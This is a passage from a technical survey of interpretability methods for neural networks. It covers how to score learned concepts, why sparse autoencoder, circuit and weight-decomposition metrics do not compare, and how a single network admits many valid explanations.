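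However, the score depends on the student. A student that already knows a concept gains nothing from being taught it, and one that is too weak may fail to learn it. Lessons that suit one kind of student may be useless to another. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) reports that when a teacher network and a student network train together, the teacher's examples work well for the student but people typically cannot interpret them. Training the two networks alternately produced examples that people could understand. Schut and colleagues therefore had good reason to test whether people, as well as a network, could learn the concepts.

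The score also applies more directly to a set of positions than to the vector that selected them. The student receives only those positions and AlphaZero's moves, so two vectors that selected the same positions would get the same score. The test does not change the vector's activity inside AlphaZero to see whether the program plays differently, so a concept could be highly teachable without being part of how AlphaZero chooses its moves.

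Some work outside games has used the concept more directly in teaching. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) extracted concepts from NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a logical formula can be made true. A simpler network failed to learn the task with the usual training loss but succeeded with a loss defined by the concepts. This is stronger evidence that the concepts themselves contained the knowledge. As in chess, the correct answer does not depend on either network.

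### Scoring chess ideas directly

A strong engine can also be used to score chess ideas automatically, based on the goal of winning. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) require each idea, or motif, to be a short program that returns true or false for a position. Stockfish plays on from a good move and from a weaker one, producing positions that keep an advantage and positions that lack it. A third group, called nearby negatives, comes from following the good line for a while and then making a mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups, each of which contains eight unseen positions.

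The third group catches accidental differences. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" was true of the good positions and false of the ordinary bad ones. It was also true of a nearby negative, so it had little to do with why the good positions were good.

Press and Golubev then let language models search for motifs. In each of 100 rounds, a model proposes a motif and a program checks it against 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The program keeps a motif if it is true more often in winning positions and does not largely duplicate a better one. Motifs that Anthropic's Fable 5 found through this search averaged 0.296 on the test described above, compared with 0.031 for motifs it wrote when asked directly.

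Even 0.296 is low, because a function that returned true or false at random would average about 0.35, with each of its three accuracies near one half. The search would reject such a function because it would be true equally often in winning and losing positions, but on the test alone it would rank above the best model's motifs.

Other evidence suggests that the test measures something real. Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators from sets of motifs, and the evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often. Fifteen titled players chose between pairs of explanations and preferred the higher-scoring one in 60.8% of 232 choices, although the 95% confidence interval (49.8% to 71.5%) just includes the 50% expected by chance. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time.

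Automated search can find and rank concepts about chess, at least roughly, because an engine can label any number of positions as good or bad. Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure the engine's internal reasoning. A motif may accurately describe why a position is winning without corresponding to anything in Stockfish's network.

### What could replace the game result in a language model

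Schut and colleagues suggest that their method could apply to other systems but did not try it. Most of the procedure would transfer to a language model. An early version of the model could be the student, with prompts in place of chess positions and agreement on the next word in place of agreement on the next move.

Agreement with AlphaZero is a useful measure because AlphaZero wins. But if a language model repeats a common misconception, a student that learns to repeat it also gets full marks for agreement. Real text is a more independent standard, since a program can check whether the student has become better at predicting what people wrote. However, this test would reward a concept that helps the student predict website boilerplate as readily as one that helps it follow an argument.

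Another option is to measure how well the student retains the concept separately from the student's performance on the task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) transfers concepts from a teacher to a student and reports both. Its method beat the best competing method on each measure, by 5.54 in how well probes could recover the teacher's concepts and by 0.33 in task accuracy. A student can evidently absorb much more of a teacher's concepts while barely improving at the task, so someone has to decide which measure matters.

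Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with test suites provide a measure closer to the result of a game. A researcher could use them to test whether the student solves more problems after studying a concept, regardless of what the teacher would have answered. The score would cover only the concepts needed for such problems. In chess every concept contributes to the same result, but a language model also summarises, advises and converses, and a concept that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another. To score such concepts on one scale, a researcher would first have to decide how much each task counts.

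## Why scores for neurons, features, circuits and weight components do not compare

Every method that divides up a network is designed to minimize some quantity, such as an SAE's reconstruction error, and researchers can use that quantity to rank the method's own results. An agent that invents a new kind of unit needs a score that also works across methods. The existing scores don't, because each method measures a different error and counts a different thing.

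### What each method minimises

A list of every neuron's value describes a layer with no error, so neurons would score best if accuracy were the only measure. But Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is needlessly long. The other methods look for fewer or simpler parts, which usually makes their descriptions less accurate.

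A common training loss for an SAE is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, z₁, z₂ and so on are the activities of the latents, and λ sets how heavily activity is penalized. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, gives this as one of several formulations. The second term stands in for L0, a measure of sparsity. According to *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024), researchers use sparsity in turn as a proxy for how understandable a latent is, because ratings of understandability are often expensive and cannot guide training directly.

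Both terms depend on the scale of the layer. If every activation and every latent doubles, the first term grows fourfold and the second twofold, even though the SAE describes the layer just as well as before. Even losses from two layers of the same network therefore need some rescaling before they can be compared.

For a circuit C, the quantity to minimise is

L_task(C) + λ · size(C),

where L_task is the error on one chosen task when only the circuit is working normally. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, learn an on-off switch for every node, which may be a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between layers. They freeze each switched-off node at its average activity. Their main result for a network is the number of edges, or nonzero weights joining the remaining nodes, in the smallest circuit that reaches a set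 task loss, normally 0.15. If they measure loss in the usual way, that corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Other researchers measure how far a circuit departs from the full network instead of how well it does the task. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) that the field uses "faithfulness" for both measures. If one part of a network causes mistakes, a circuit without that part would do better on the task but reproduce the network less closely.

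Weight decomposition has at least three quantities to keep small. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first method of this kind, Braun and colleagues penalise the following:

1. the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components;
2. the difference between the network's output and the output from only the k components that contribute most on that input;
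3. the complexity of those k components, measured roughly by how many independent directions their matrices contain.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, the method that recovered the five columns in the toy network, makes every component a matrix of the simplest kind, a single column multiplied by a single row. It also replaces the fixed number k with a learned importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 for each component c on each input x. Apart from a helper term that repeats the second one layer at a time, the loss that Bushnaq and colleagues use is

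(1/N) Σ (W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ)² + β₁ D(f(x | W′), f(x | W)) + β₃ Σ_c |g_c(x)|ᵖ.

The first term requires the components U_c V_cᵀ to add up to the N original weights, W. The second compares the original output with the output from altered weights W′. To get W′, each component is multiplied by g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c, where g_c is its importance and r_c is drawn at random between 0 and 1. For example, a component with importance 0.4 and a random draw of 0.5 keeps 70% of its strength. The last term keeps the importances low.

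Braun and colleagues also call the first requirement "faithfulness", but they distinguish it from the faithfulness of a circuit. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so a decomposition could reproduce everything the network does without adding up to its weights.

Methods for finding circuits and weight components also use different criteria for when a part is unnecessary. Suppose two parts always push an output by equal and opposite amounts. Gao and colleagues' procedure can switch both off without affecting performance on the task, so neither counts toward the circuit's size. The random draws in stochastic parameter decomposition usually weaken one part more than the other, which changes the output, so both must count as important.

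In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues add an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to weaken supposedly unimportant components, and they call the method VPD. The measured error depends on how long the adversary searches. The divergence between the altered and original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.26 after 160. They don't know how much resistance to the adversary to require, since a strong enough one can also exploit random noise in parts of the network that hardly matter.

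| Unit | What has to match | What the method counts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | The activations at one place in the network | Latents active at each input position |
| Circuit | Performance or behaviour on one task | Nodes or edges for the whole task |
| Weight component | The weights, and the output when other components weaken | Components important at each input position |

Published counts are not comparable because they cover different things. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite an SAE with an L0 of 65 for one layer of GPT-2. VPD needs an average of 205 components per position, across 24 weight matrices on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues found a circuit with 9 edges, but only for choosing between a single and a double quotation mark. If one of these numbers improved, there would be no reason to expect the others to improve.

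### Three colours and three shapes

The scores can conflict even for two SAEs with no reconstruction error. Suppose every input to a network has one of three colours and one of three shapes, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The network represents each colour and shape as an arrow of length 1, with all six arrows at right angles to one another. The activation for a red square is the red arrow plus the square arrow.

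A factored dictionary has one latent for each colour and one for each shape, while a combined dictionary has one latent for each pairing, such as "red square".

| | Factored dictionary | Combined dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 6 | 9 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Bits needed to name the active latents | log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 | log₂ 9 = 3.17 |

The combined dictionary scores better on sparsity and, by a smaller margin, on the SAE training penalty. If every dictionary entry has length 1, the factored latents have a total activity of 2 and the combined latent has an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The factored dictionary scores better on dictionary size. The two tie on code length, because each message must identify one of nine equally likely inputs.

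The tie depends on using a code in which sender and receiver both know that exactly one colour and one shape are present. A code that allowed any two of the six latents would have to distinguish 15 pairs, which would take 3.91 bits. A full description-length score would also include the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself.

The choice matters much more with more attributes. For ten attributes with three values each, a factored dictionary would need 30 latents, with ten active at once, while a combined one would need 59,049, with one active. The code lengths would again be equal, at 15.8 bits. A search rewarded only for lower L0 would choose the combined dictionary.

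Ayonrinde and colleagues derive the same preference for two concepts that can occur separately or together. Adding a latent for "both" lowers L0 by the probability that both occur. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report something similar in real SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained SAEs on the dictionaries of other SAEs and found that latents often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. They advise researchers either to look for basic units in some other way or to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

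The scores for other units don't resolve the disagreement. Which dictionary gives the smaller circuit depends on the behaviour being explained. A circuit for saying whether an object is red needs one latent from the factored dictionary but three from the combined one. A circuit for saying whether the object is a red square needs two from the factored dictionary but one from the combined one.

Weight decomposition can rule out the combined version, but the reason is the form of its components and has little to do with the activations. Suppose the next step multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, and any change in the result affects the output. A red square's activation equals that of a red circle plus that of a blue square, minus that of a blue circle. A matrix that gives zero for those three inputs must also give zero for a red square, so no weight component can act on red squares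 alone. An SAE latent can respond to red squares alone because it has a threshold. This result therefore leaves open which dictionary describes the activations better.

### Treating every unit as a mediator

One proposal for common ground is to judge each unit by what happens when somebody changes it. In the study of causes, a mediator is anything through which an input affects an output. Mueller and colleagues treat neurons, layers, directions and sets of parts as mediators of different types, and measure their importance by the indirect effect

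IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input and m is some measure of the output. The first term is m when the mediator z has its normal value, z₁, and the second is m after a researcher sets z to another value, z₂.

In the toy network with five inputs and two middle neurons, output 1 is 0.69 when input 1 is on. Setting the first middle neuron to zero reduces output 1 to zero, as does switching off either the SAE latent or the weight component for input 1. All three therefore have an indirect effect of 0.69.

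When only input 2 is on, switching off the latent or the weight component for input 1 changes nothing, but setting the first neuron to zero lowers output 2 from 0.69 to 0.59 and raises output 3 from 0 to 0.25. Measured on a single scale, the neuron also affects how the network handles other inputs, while the latent and the component are specific to one input.

Setting both neurons to zero removes the whole middle layer and has an indirect effect of 0.69 on whichever output was on. By that measure, no unit could be more important than the layer, but naming it doesn't explain how the network tells its inputs apart. The indirect effect is defined for a fixed network, input, output measure and replacement value, but the mediator can be any size. A score based on it would therefore also need a penalty for size.

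Mueller and colleagues compare the practical trade-offs between mediator types. Layers are few enough to test one by one but too coarse to explain much. Researchers can also list all the neurons, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. Directions can match concepts more closely, but there are infinitely many candidates, and finding the right ones requires training extra parameters. They argue that the best choice depends on whether the researcher wants to locate a behaviour, explain it or check a hypothesis about it.

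The score for a neuron or a latent can also depend on the value that replaces its activation, which may be zero, an average or the value from another input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that switching off weights avoids the need to choose a replacement activation. Comparing a latent with a weight component would therefore involve two different interventions, even if both effects were measured at the same output.

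When Mueller and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, most studies compared a method only with others that used the same type of mediator. They list five qualities to measure in a circuit: faithfulness, generalisation to other data, completeness, absence of superfluous parts, and ease of understanding. They also report little agreement on which qualities to measure or how. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues argue for standardised evaluation and propose five dimensions of their own. Such a list would make reports easier to compare but would not by itself settle how to rank two units that excel on different dimensions.

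### Replacing the same layers with different units

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to compare weight components directly with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses sparse latents to predict a layer's output from its input. They replaced all four of their language model's MLPs (the blocks that contain its neurons) with each method's sparse version, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.

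This holds the network, the layers to replace and the measure of damage constant. Comparing the number of active units still requires a way to convert between kinds of unit, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that there is no straightforward one. In this model, a weight component in an MLP has one list of 768 numbers and one of 3,072, or 3,840 in total. A latent in a single-layer transcoder has two lists of 768, or 1,536 numbers. A latent that reads from the first layer and writes to all four has 3,840.

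They therefore tried three ways of counting: active units per module, active units for each MLP's output, and total active parameters. VPD did less damage at a given level of sparsity under all three, so the way of counting probably didn't produce the result.

The first result partly reflected what each method was trained to do. VPD learns to preserve the model's final output, which the test was also based on, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's output. When the team trained the methods on matched objectives, VPD lost its clear lead, although it held up better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they lack a general measure of how simple a component's computation is, so counting the numbers in the component is a stopgap.

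### Circuit size at equal loss

Gao and colleagues get a more uniform count by changing the network instead of the unit. They train language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, which leaves about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then find the smallest circuits for 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations.

The main comparison was between a sparse model and an ordinary, dense one with similar losses on the training text. It used the same tasks, pruning method and definitions of node and edge for both models, and compared circuits that reached the same task loss. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing the circuits' nodes also badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks.

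Some of that gap may come from measuring size by the number of edges. In a dense network, ten neurons that all read from the same ten channels account for 100 edges, whereas sparse training has already removed most such connections. Having fewer connections to study is still an advantage, but the figure does not show that each sparse circuit is 16 times easier to understand.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also compares sparse with dense models, using a single weight as the unit. It reports that many nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Both studies compare different networks using the same unit, but an agent looking for a better way to describe an existing network has to compare different units within that network.

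Retraining a large model in sparse form is also impractical. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. To begin explaining existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks translating between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This is preliminary evidence that a sparse circuit can help explain a dense model.

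Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and two of their circuits illustrate why. The circuit for closing a string uses 9 of the 41 edges attached to its main components. The circuit for counting nested brackets uses only 4 edges, but its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The team expects the larger circuit to be traceable without examples of the task and the smaller one to be difficult to trace that way.

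They checked their account of the bracket circuit by using it to predict a failure. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and lead the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

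## Why one network has many valid decompositions

Even after a researcher settles on one kind of unit and one score, several explanations can score equally well. This can happen in a small network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Two hidden units each compute |x₁ − x₂|, which equals XOR on these inputs, and the network outputs 1 when their sum exceeds 0.5.

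If exactly one input is on, the sum is 2. Setting either hidden unit to zero lowers the sum to 1, and the answer is still right. A circuit with either hidden unit alone therefore works perfectly. The two circuits are the same size and share no hidden unit, and no smaller circuit works.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if the stated criteria leave exactly one valid answer. "The smallest circuit that always gives the right answer" is not identifiable for the XOR network, because two one-unit circuits fit that description. If a circuit must also be necessary, meaning that removing it breaks the behaviour, neither one-unit circuit qualifies, since the remaining unit takes over. The only valid circuit then contains both units.

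Weights have the same problem. Suppose a weight matrix W is the sum of two simple pieces, each a column times a row: W = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ. With the columns collected in a matrix A and the rows in a matrix B, this is W = AB. For any invertible matrix R,

W = AB = (AR)(R⁻¹B),

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. If R has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the new pieces are a₁(b₁ − b₂)ᵀ and (a₁ + a₂)b₂ᵀ, and multiplying them out gives the original sum. There are infinitely many choices of R, so the requirement that components add up to the weights can't identify them.

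This is one reason Bushnaq and colleagues also want as few components as possible to matter on each input. That requirement can select between the two decompositions, but which one it selects depends on the data. Let b₁ and b₂ be perpendicular unit vectors. If the network's inputs are b₁ and b₂, each input activates only one of the original pieces, but b₂ activates both new ones. If the inputs are b₁ and b₁ + b₂, each input activates only one of the new pieces, but b₁ + b₂ activates both original ones.

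### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this problem is in networks so small that a program can try nearly every explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They tested two research strategies on it.

One strategy finds a circuit first and then works out what its neurons compute. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave every right answer with the rest of the network removed. An interpretation then assigned each neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. More than one gate can fit the same neuron. For example, a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is between 1 and 2.

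The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry it out. XOR can be computed as "x₁ or x₂, but not both" or as "x₁ without x₂, or x₂ without x₁", and these two algorithms have different intermediate steps. The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher copies one of the algorithm's intermediate values from a run on one input into a run on another, does the same with the matching activations in the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues accepted only matches that passed every time.

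| What might have been unique | What the search found in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 perfect circuits |
| The interpretation of a given circuit | 536 on average |
| The algorithm | Perfect matches for both of the algorithms tested |
| The location of a given algorithm | 159 perfect matches in all for the two algorithms |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 45,500 explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the strategy that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

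Training on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the counts, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Large networks trained on many tasks may therefore be less ambiguous than toy ones. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The circuit counts exaggerate the difficulty in one respect, because they mix large circuits with small ones. The search of the XOR network included perfect circuits of every size, and the comparison across network sizes excluded only those that kept about 70% or more of the network. A researcher who preferred small circuits could discard many of those counted. Méloux and colleagues reply that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely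 different explanation. Their doubt is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the network does, but a search only needs a rule for preferring one candidate to another, such as counting nodes.

### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can run the same kind of search many times and compare the results. Two 2026 studies did this and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

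Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence, so after a prompt like "A B C D … A B C", the model should produce D. The team varied only how common the words were in the models' training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran three extractions for each of these five conditions in each model. They extracted the circuits with ACDC, a program that removes connections, or edges, that hardly affect the model's output.

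Circuits from different conditions had an average overlap (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Word frequency explained little of the difference between circuits, because repeated extractions from the same condition overlapped only slightly more, at 0.80 and 0.39.

The circuits nevertheless worked about equally well. Edges that appeared in only one condition's circuits helped 81% to 97% as much on the other conditions as on their own. A circuit from one extraction also kept its accuracy to within about 2% on examples drawn for another extraction from the same band. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from a class of interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

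The XOR network helps explain an odd result from the largest model. The edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered 99% or more. If a model has spare routes, different circuits may use different ones, and the edges they share may not include a complete route. In the XOR network, each one-unit circuit is perfect, but their overlap contains no hidden unit, so it computes nothing.

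Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the researcher's choices instead of the words. GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The choices, all from published software, included how to remove an edge, how to score a circuit and how large a circuit could be. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about where in the model the behaviour takes place and how widely it is spread.

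The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, and 73% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers. Two circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on only 60% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence that such circuits are not interchangeable.

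| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models and main task | Five Pythia models, copying a sequence | GPT-2 small, choosing a name |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of examples | Seven choices about method |
| Overlap between circuits | Averages from 0.37 to 0.80 | Median 0.04 |
| Same verdict on an example | 78% to 93%, leaving out the smallest model | 60% |

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of circuits. Makou and colleagues set the size threshold for each model so that circuits stayed reasonably faithful, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and their average accuracy rose with size from 51%, about what guessing between the two names would give, to 95%.

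The difference in size also limits the overlap. A circuit with 10 edges and one with 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.001, and such pairs make up 18% of Mahale's total. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, the share of conflicting pairs fell from 73% to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes conflicted in 38% of pairs, so the real circuits carried some information about location, but not much.

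The two studies also used different search methods. Mahale used methods that estimate every edge's importance from gradients. Makou and colleagues had rejected one of these because, in their four larger models, its circuits reached only 2% to 15% accuracy at the sizes ACDC needed.

The studies also test different meanings of "interchangeable". Makou and colleagues show mainly that circuits are equally accurate on each other's examples, whereas kappa measures whether they fail on the same ones. In the four larger Pythia models, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on their own condition. At those rates, two circuits with unrelated errors would both be right or both be wrong on about 79% to 92% of examples, almost exactly the range Makou and colleagues observed. Their agreement figures therefore don't show that the circuits fail on the same examples. In Mahale's study, kappa stayed below 0.05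 even at sizes where the circuits were usually right.

Both results can be true, because good circuits may be interchangeable for performing the task but not for predicting which inputs will cause an error. Mahale's evidence comes from one model and one task, so it doesn't show how often circuits differ in this way. Either way, many different circuits would rank equally on a score based only on accuracy and size.

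### Features that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same question in a simpler form. An SAE starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If SAEs recover the features that a model really uses, SAEs trained with different seeds should find mostly the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. They matched each latent in one SAE with a partner in the other, and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. (Identical directions score 1, and directions at right angles score 0.) By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents for a layer of Pythia 160M, and only 30% for larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine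 SAEs on the Pythia layer, each with a different seed, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents had a clear meaning, so a single training run misses features that a researcher might want. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the many local optima in the SAE's loss function. They recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a list of the model's true features.

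Leask and colleagues say such a list would have to be unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They call a set of units that meets these conditions canonical. They test completeness by stitching, which means moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents repeated what the smaller SAE already represented and made its reconstructions worse. Others improved the reconstructions, which showed that the smaller SAE was incomplete. Larger SAEs did better on completeness but not on atomicity. For example, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

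A more optimistic reply is that better training can make SAEs consistent. *Position* reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents from different runs on a language model's activations, using TopK SAEs, which allow exactly k latents to be active at once. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's result than it seems to. The average would be 0.80 if 60% of the latents matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, and only that 60% would count as shared by the stricter standard.

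*Position* also adapts a theorem that gives conditions for a unique answer. Suppose two dictionaries of the same size both rebuild the data exactly, using at most k latents at a time. Suppose also that within each dictionary, different combinations of up to k latents always produce different activations (the spark condition). If the data contain a suitable set of examples, the two dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scale of their entries.

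The number of examples in that set is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary. For 16 latents with 3 active, that is 940,800. In an artificial test of that size, TopK SAEs learned a dictionary with 0.97 similarity to the correct one from only 50,000 examples, so a researcher may need less data than the theorem requires. But for 16,384 latents with 64 active, a common size in practice, the number has more than 360 digits, and real SAEs don't reach zero error either.

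The theorem also assumes a fixed k and dictionary size. In the earlier example with three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents with two active rebuilt every activation exactly, and so did a dictionary of nine with one active. Both satisfy the spark condition. Two research teams that chose different settings could therefore each get consistent dictionaries across their own runs and still disagree about whether "red square" is one feature or two.

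In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear under a new seed. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Switching off unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when the team switched off four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely they are active.

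Few of the unstable latents reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. This is what one would expect from the matrix R. If several features lie in one plane, many different sets of directions can describe that plane, and each SAE may learn a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 nearly every time, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows the mechanism is possible, though it may not account for every unstable latent in a real model.

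With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens of text. The older kind of SAE, which penalises activity instead of fixing k, had almost no unstable latents but rebuilt the activations less accurately. Pooling latents from many runs and keeping the most reproducible ones gave a stable dictionary without this loss of accuracy, but required training several SAEs to get one.

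Consistency between runs could serve as an automatic score for unfamiliar units, as teachability does in chess. It can also expose a meaningless result. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

But a search that maximised consistency could easily inflate its score by starting every run from the same weights. A shared seed may already have had this effect by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, had started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains another team's success in matching features between layers. Even consistency between runs that start from different weights can show only that a method keeps finding the same units, which may not be the most useful ones.

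### When any algorithm fits any network

In the examples so far, many explanations are valid but far more are not. Some criteria are so permissive that every explanation meets them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found this problem in causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions.

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most researchers use linear maps, which only add and rescale activations, but the theory does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs still produce different activations.

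Suppose a hidden layer only copies the binary inputs x₁ and x₂, and later layers compute XOR from them. A sufficiently flexible map can relabel the contents of the hidden layer as the pair (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂). This loses no information, because each of the four inputs gets its own pair. An intervention test then replaces the first label with its value from another run, translates the pair back into activations and runs the remaining layers. The output will always equal the first label. For example, the input (1, 1) has the labels (0, 1). Changing the first label to 1 gives (1, 1), which translates back to the input (0, 1), and the network outputs 1. By this test, the hidden layer has already computed XOR, even though it only copies the inputs.

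Sutter and colleagues then showed that the problem occurs in practice. They trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, using the name-choosing task that Mahale studied, and reached 100% accuracy on interchange interventions. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task, so the map can in effect supply computation that the model lacks.

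Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but there is evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, but they found that simpler maps were enough as training went on. A score combining the map's accuracy and complexity could therefore distinguish a trained model from a random one, if researchers agreed on how large a gain in accuracy should justify a given increase in complexity.

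### Many correct answers and one ranking

These results don't rule out a verifier for interpretability, even though they mean that a network has no single right decomposition. Matrix multiplication also has many correct algorithms, and it is one of the most successful subjects for automated search.

The ordinary way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. For example, the top right entry of the product should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method adds a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) to (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, which gives the same result, and it uses each of these two products again in another entry. The method also works on blocks of larger matrices, and applying it repeatedly makes the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grow roughly as n^2.81 instead of n³.

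Infinitely many methods use seven multiplications. One way to make a new one is to insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two matrices being multiplied, as in AB = (AR)(R⁻¹B), the same step that made weight components ambiguous. Mathematicians treat methods that differ only by such changes as equivalent, but larger matrices have many methods that are not equivalent. AlphaTensor, DeepMind's 2022 search system, found thousands of nonequivalent methods for four-by-four matrices.

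Having many correct methods did not hinder the search, because a program can check and rank them. It checks a proposed method exactly by multiplying out its terms and comparing them with the definition, and it ranks the correct methods by how many multiplications they use. Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies four-by-four matrices in 49 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which ranks it above every method that uses 49, however many there are.

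A verifier therefore needs a test that rejects wrong answers and an agreed way to rank the rest, but not a unique right answer. Step 2 of the argument, that interpretability has no crisp verifier for its units, must depend on the lack of such a ranking, since the number of valid explanations alone doesn't support it. Researchers could already create a ranking for circuits by fixing the task, the test inputs, the way to remove an edge and the penalty for size. A program could then score every circuit, with many ties, but researchers would still have to agree that higher-scoring circuits were better explanations.

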